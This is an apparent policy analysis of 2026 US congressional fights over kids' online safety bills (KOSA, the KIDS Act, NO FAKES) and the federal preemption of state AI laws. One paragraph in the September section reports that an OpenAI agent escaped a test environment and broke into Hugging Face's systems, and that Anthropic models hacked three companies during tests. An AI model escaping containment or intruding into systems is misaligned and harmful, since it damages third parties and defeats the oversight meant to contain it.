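
The next day, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child and later suffered from depression and anxiety. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reported that half was compensation and half was punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% of the total and Google for the rest.

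Meta's $4.2 million share was trivial for the company, but it faced thousands of similar lawsuits. If 2,000 of them ended with the same award against Meta, it would owe $8.4 billion. Many would probably fail or settle for less, but the risk still gave Meta a strong reason to ask Congress for help.

Godoy (2026), who had seen the proposed language, reports in *Exclusive-Meta lobbies Congress for protection from child-harm lawsuits* that Meta asked for online companies to be "immune from suit or liability under state law" for claims about children's online safety. Because KOSA would let only the FTC enforce its duty of care, Meta's addition would have left the FTC, instead of thousands of plaintiffs, as almost the only body able to sue a company over a harmful design.

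Godoy reported that legislators had given no sign of adopting the language. Axios quoted Cantwell as saying that the Senate was "not interested" in preempting cases like the one in California. She was criticizing the House bill, which she believed would have prevented such cases.

Blackburn said on 17 June that the verdicts had made technology companies more willing to work with Washington on AI legislation, MLex reported. There is some other evidence for this. Representatives of Meta and Google told Senate staff that a planned hearing would add to the bad publicity from the litigation, according to a Politico report quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills, and a potential giveaway*.

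But the verdicts also made state law more valuable. Juries had held companies responsible under state law that the package might have weakened, while KOSA was still waiting for a vote. An advocate could reasonably conclude that the companies had become willing to bargain because the states and courts were succeeding, and that this was a bad time to limit either.

### The companies wanted different packages

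The companies at the White House meeting all wanted one national standard in place of state AI laws, but Meta had the most to gain from the package as reported. Meta dropped its opposition to KOSA because the package included preemption and the app store age checks, according to *Why did Meta change its mind*, which cited Politico. This was a real concession because, according to Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026), Meta had helped derail KOSA in 2024 and spent $26.3 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other technology company. Some House Republicans might have found the bill easier to support once Meta stopped fighting it.

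Josh Golin of Fairplay, a child safety group, told Axios that Meta did not mind the duty of care as long as it got its "pound of flesh in return". In August a Meta official said a law would have been better than a legal settlement because it would also bind competitors. Both accounts could be true. A company that expects courts to force it to change its products has good reason to want its rivals to make the same changes.

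Apple, Microsoft, X, Snap and Pinterest already supported KOSA, according to Fight for the Future, and OpenAI had endorsed it in May. Blackburn therefore did not need to offer preemption to win most of these companies over. The app store bill attracted Meta but would have burdened Apple and Google, which gave them a reason to lobby against the package. Removing the bill would have taken away much of Meta's reason to cooperate.

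How much OpenAI gained from Blackburn's package would have depended on the wording. In June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over child safety, alleging that the company broke consumer protection law by misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. Blackburn had said that states would keep their consumer protection powers. If they did, her package might have blocked new state laws on chatbots without stopping lawsuits like Florida's.

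The industry could also spend money against its opponents in elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by AI companies, spent millions against Alex Bores, a New York legislator known for AI safety bills, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Bores lost, but the Tech Oversight Project wrote on the day of the vote that his supporters had outspent his opponents and that the attacks had made him a national figure. A Democratic senator deciding how to vote on preemption could have concluded from the race either that opposing the industry was politically risky or that its attacks could raise an opponent's profile.

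### Who needed the deal more?

Without a deal, the White House would still have had an executive order and some influence over Republican legislatures. But state laws on powerful models would have stayed in force, more would probably have followed, and the next Senate might have been less friendly to the White House. Blackburn would have kept KOSA's 76 sponsors, Cruz's promise, and two other bills that had cleared committee. The state protections she had praised in 2025 would also have survived. By her argument that year, no deal was better than limiting the states without strong federal rules.

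So the White House had more to lose if the talks failed, but Blackburn's advantage shrank as time passed. Her alternatives could get her bills through Senate committees, and perhaps through the full Senate, but the House could still reject the duty of care, and she had only about six months left to win it over. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* said it was hard to imagine Congress agreeing on AI legislation with so much else on its agenda. Axios expected the August recess and the election to make any deal difficult.

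Blackburn did not make full use of her bargaining position. In April she had called the GUARD Act a red line, but by June her office was describing a package without it. She also promised a text within days and said the two sides had found a good balance on preemption, which would have made walking away more embarrassing for her. The White House had made no public commitment that it would have to take back if it left the talks.

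Blackburn had a real alternative in the Senate. The Commerce Committee approved KOSA by voice vote that summer, as a separate bill with her own amendments, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The bill still had to get past House leaders, and the White House had not yet shown that it could help her with that.

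## What became of the package after June?

Congress had not passed the package by early December 2026, and lawmakers were handling its parts separately. A Senate committee had approved KOSA, apparently without preemption. Ted Cruz had blocked a quick vote on the NO FAKES Act. Other lawmakers were leading the negotiations over state AI laws. Blackburn had won the election for governor and had about six weeks left in the Senate.

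### The House finds Democratic votes

When Brett Guthrie's committee approved the KIDS Act in March, only Republicans voted for it. Democrats objected that the bill, which combined 12 measures, would override too many state laws without replacing them with an adequate federal standard. On 22 June, Guthrie and Frank Pallone announced a deal. The new text would make the federal rules a minimum that state laws could exceed, according to a source close to the talks cited in Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). It would also protect minors' privacy and create a federal registry of data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal information. Whitford (2026) noted in *US House child safety plan shows movement on preemption, 'knowledge'* that Republicans also seemed to compromise on when a platform counts as knowing that a user is a minor.

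House Republicans won Democratic support partly by leaving stricter state laws alone, while Blackburn was asking Democrats to limit such laws in exchange for stronger federal rules. The House deal also included the privacy provisions, so it is hard to tell how many Democrats were persuaded just by leaving state laws alone. But after 22 June, Democrats could vote for a child safety bill without taking power from the states.

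House leaders brought the bill up on 29 June under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that bars floor amendments and requires support from two-thirds of the members voting. It passed 267 to 117, with 11 more votes than it needed. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that negotiators had still been changing the text three days earlier. They dropped an instruction that companies' safety policies account for technical feasibility, and this change probably made the bill stricter. They also dropped a statement that the bill did not require companies to weaken encryption.

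Blumenthal had already called the revised House text "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). After the vote, he and Blackburn promised in a joint statement from her office not to "greenlight hollow reforms". They said that without the duty of care, the bill would let companies keep profiting from children while parents deal with the consequences.

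Other critics feared the bill would make things worse. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, said it would help social media companies in court by letting them argue that Congress had chosen not to give them a duty to design safe products. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expected platforms to start demanding driver's licenses or face scans, because they could avoid liability only by working out which users were teenagers.

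### The Oval Office meeting of 20 July

Three weeks after the House vote, Blackburn, Cruz and other Republican senators met Trump in the Oval Office to discuss her package. He did not endorse it. Afterward, Blackburn said Trump understood that federal standards were "absolutely imperative" before the end of that Congress, according to Duball. She also said the meeting was to "continue our discussions on the best path forward", which suggests that the important questions were still open, although in mid-June she had expected to publish a text within days.

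Politico's anonymous sources said Cruz doubted that the package could pass the Senate, while Punchbowl News later reported that he would back it. Both reports could be true, since Cruz could expect the package to fail and still be willing to vote for it. His public offer of support on 21 July depended on Blackburn introducing a bill with narrow preemption, and there is no sign that she did.

Blackburn was also running out of time. As of 21 July, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left that year. Cruz was reportedly considering a committee session on AI bills for 29 July, but Duball thought Cruz would probably need the administration's approval before bringing up her package. Cruz later canceled an AI session planned before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. That left the preemption half of the trade off the committee's schedule.

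*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that ParentsSOS, a group of families whose children died after being harmed online, asked Cruz and Maria Cantwell to take up KOSA unchanged, with both its duty of care and its protection for state laws. Blackburn could not fully meet that request and also give the White House the preemption she had described in June.

Another family publicly objected to the White House's methods that month. In its deal over the Meta and Google executives' testimony, the White House had backed a bill named after James Woods, who died by suicide at 17 after someone blackmailed him on Instagram. Woods's parents said the bill was "never intended to become a political bargaining chip". That deal did not involve Blackburn's package, but it shows that the people a trade over child safety is supposed to help could strongly object to it.

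### KOSA clears the committee

On 5 August, the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA by voice vote. Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal’s Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) described the vote as unanimous. In *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), published by Blackburn's office, the two senators called the approval "a major victory" for parents and said they looked forward to sending the bill to the president.

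The committee appears to have approved KOSA without any limit on state AI laws. It handled KOSA as a separate bill, and neither the announcement from Blackburn's office nor Birnbaum's *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (2026), a Bloomberg report, mentions preemption. The lack of opposition also suggests there was no such limit, because Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had attacked the idea of tying child safety to AI preemption in June and would have been unlikely to let it pass without objecting.

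KOSA was one of four child safety proposals that the committee approved that day, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Together, the proposals would also cover some of what KOSA leaves out, by requiring AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to protect children's privacy and offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of a chatbot. So the committee had found a way to regulate chatbots for children without the June package, which barely mentioned chatbots.

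Critics still raised the same objections to KOSA. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said it would give "federal bureaucrats a bigger say over what kids can read", and digital rights activists still expected it to lead to intrusive age checks. The House was a bigger obstacle, because its members defended their own bill as a significant step forward. The two chambers planned to start negotiating a compromise after the August recess, but by early December there was no sign of an agreement on the duty of care or of a vote on KOSA in the full Senate.

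### A different trade in September

While KOSA was pending, three other senators were negotiating over state AI laws. Amy Klobuchar announced on 30 July that she and John Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the recess, Whitford reported for MLex. Cruz joined them. In September he wrote that they were working on catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Gold's sources thought the senators' bill was the only one on AI safety with a chance before 2027.

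Events over the summer had made such a bill more urgent. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests. In September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress’ AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, wrote that the resignation had largely motivated the senators' bill. But the resignation can't have started the work, because Klobuchar had announced the bill more than a month earlier.

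The senators published no text, but two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks described the terms to Reuters. Stan (2026) summarized them in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, though it was unclear how many.

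The September draft would let the government step in before anyone used a finished model that government testers believe could help someone make a biological weapon. That is a much stronger power than the FTC would have under KOSA's duty of care, which it would usually enforce after a platform had put a harmful feature in front of children. The negotiators were still arguing over how far the new power should extend and who should run the safety tests.

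Like Blackburn's package, this bargain offered federal rules in exchange for limits on the states, but it dealt with catastrophic risks, while hers was mainly about children and likenesses. As her office described it, her package would probably have left California's law on the most powerful models in force. A federal law on catastrophic risks would be much more likely to override that law. That was closer to what the administration had wanted since March.

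Klobuchar's agreement to negotiate is also evidence that some Democrats would consider preemption if they got strong enough safety rules for AI developers, though nobody had yet asked her colleagues to vote. Blackburn had mostly offered Democrats bills they already supported.

Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, an undated summary of reporting by Punchbowl, says that disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. The evidence about these private talks is thin and secondhand, but the bill had not become law by the end of November.

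### Cruz blocks the NO FAKES Act

On 30 September, Blackburn tried to pass the NO FAKES Act on its own. She asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill immediately, without a recorded vote, unless a senator objects. This avoids the normal process, which can take days of floor time and 60 votes to end debate. If a senator objects, the majority leader can still schedule an ordinary vote on the bill.

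Cruz objected on the floor. He argued that the bill was not ready because it might restrict free speech, according to Raw Story's summary of a Politico report. His examples were satire from sites like The Onion and the AI-generated images and videos that Trump regularly shares. "I am happy to work with you," he told Blackburn. "But at least as of now, I object."

Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech. She said it would protect creators in Tennessee and elsewhere and help fight online scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Chris Coons, a Democratic cosponsor, said Congress had already held hearings, taken technical advice and revised the bill in committee. He called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

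The bill has an exception for satire and parody, so Cruz's Onion example is fairly weak, though cautious websites might still take satire down. Trump's videos are a harder case, because a realistic clip of an opponent saying something they never said may not count as parody. Blackburn's point about scams addressed neither worry, since Cruz was not defending fraud.

Cruz had voted for the bill in committee in June, so his objection looks like a reversal, though some senators had voted yes then on the understanding that the sponsors would keep working on free speech. Cruz had also blocked a different AI safety bill the day before he objected to this one, and he seems to have been unwilling to let AI bills through quickly, whoever sponsored them. Raw Story presents his objection as part of the feud that began when Blackburn abandoned their 2025 deal on the moratorium, which may also have been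 part of the reason.

The attempt also suggests that Blackburn no longer expected the package to advance as one bill. She had offered the NO FAKES Act in June as part of a trade, but by September she was trying to pass it without giving the White House any limits on state AI laws in return. There is no sign that the Senate voted on the act before December.

### Age checks move ahead in the states

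The remaining part of the package, age checks in app stores, made more progress outside Congress. House leaders had left the App Store Accountability Act out of their June deal. A federal judge had blocked a similar Texas law in December 2025, but an appeals court later allowed it to take effect, and in July the Supreme Court refused to block it. Lau and colleagues noted that the Supreme Court's decision was procedural, so the companies' constitutional challenge could continue. For now, Texas could make Apple and Google check ages without a federal law.

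Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced a rival bill in the Senate that month, the Digital Age Assurance Act. It would have phones and computers ask users for their age and pass an age signal to apps and websites that requested one. Asking for an age is less intrusive than verifying it, but children can enter a false one.

### The November elections

Blackburn won the election for governor on 3 November with 45.5% of the vote. Jerri Green, a Democratic member of the Memphis City Council, won 43%, and David Hatley, an independent, won 9.3%, according to Skinner (2026) in *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*. Davis (2026) reported in *Tennessee elects first female governor; Blackburn outlines plans for cost of living, infrastructure* that it was the closest race for governor of Tennessee in 130 years. The national mood probably had more to do with the narrow result than anything she did on AI,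 since a political scientist told Skinner that the state had shifted 10 to 12 points toward Democrats.

Blackburn plans to stay in the Senate until she is sworn in as governor, Rau (2026) wrote in *Sen. Marsha Blackburn could appoint her own replacement in the Senate*. Motycka, in *The Quiet Race to Be Blackburn’s Senate Replacement*, expected her to resign moments before her inauguration on 16 January 2027. That timing lets her vote until the current Congress ends on 3 January, and for almost two weeks of the next one. As governor, she could also appoint a replacement to serve until the 2028 election. She could choose someone who supports KOSA, but a new senator in the minority would have far less influence over it than she had.

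Several of Blackburn's partners are leaving too. Klobuchar won the governor's race in Minnesota and Thom Tillis is retiring, so three of the four senators who first drafted the NO FAKES Act, including Blackburn, will have left the Senate by mid-January. The September talks on catastrophic risks will also lose their leading Democrat.

### Preemption in December 2026

Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), a Lawfare analysis. KOSA and the NO FAKES Act would have to be reintroduced if they had not passed by then. Democrats will choose which versions to bring up, as Schumer had hoped when Republicans sought Democratic votes in June. That could help the duty of care, which most Senate Democrats support, and it makes a trade for broad preemption less likely.

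Congress could still attach some of these measures to a bill it must pass before the end of the year. The annual defense bill is the usual candidate, and the House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212. The AI provisions that Lau and colleagues describe cover military matters, such as human responsibility for autonomous weapons and spying on military data centers. By early December there was no clear sign that party leaders had put KOSA, the NO FAKES Act or preemption into a year-end bill.

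For a year, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws had come from the executive branch, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) pointed out on 29 November. The latest came in July, when the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast also mentions a Justice Department suit over Colorado's original AI law, which seems to conflict with the Associated Press' finding in June that the administration did not appear to have sued any state. Colorado replaced the original law in May, before a court had ruled.

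The leading House AI bill became more favorable to the states. In July, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a new version of it, called the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI. Trahan had proposed a three-year ban on state laws regulating model development in June, but on 19 November she went further than the new bill and called for "floor preemption", under which state laws stronger than the federal one would survive.

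A floor would be hard to apply to laws that differ in kind. If Congress required yearly audits and a state instead required developers to report incidents within a day, a court would have to decide which law was "more protective". A floor would also give companies much less of what they wanted, because they would still have to follow the strictest state's law.

States kept passing AI laws. Illinois's governor signed the state's bill on powerful AI models on 6 July. California enacted two more AI safety laws in September. One provides for the designation of independent organizations that assess the risks of new models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors.

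Blackburn will soon be governor of Tennessee, and it is unclear how she will treat state AI laws. The plans she outlined after the election were about the cost of living and roads. Duball suggested in July that Blackburn's views on technology could lead her to support the kind of state bills she was then trying to limit. Her record fits that, since she defended Tennessee's ELVIS Act in 2025 and has always said that states should act while Congress does not. But the White House persuaded Tennessee legislators to narrow an AI bill in April, and it could ask her to help narrow others. If she vetoed a bill, the legislature could override her with a simple majority.
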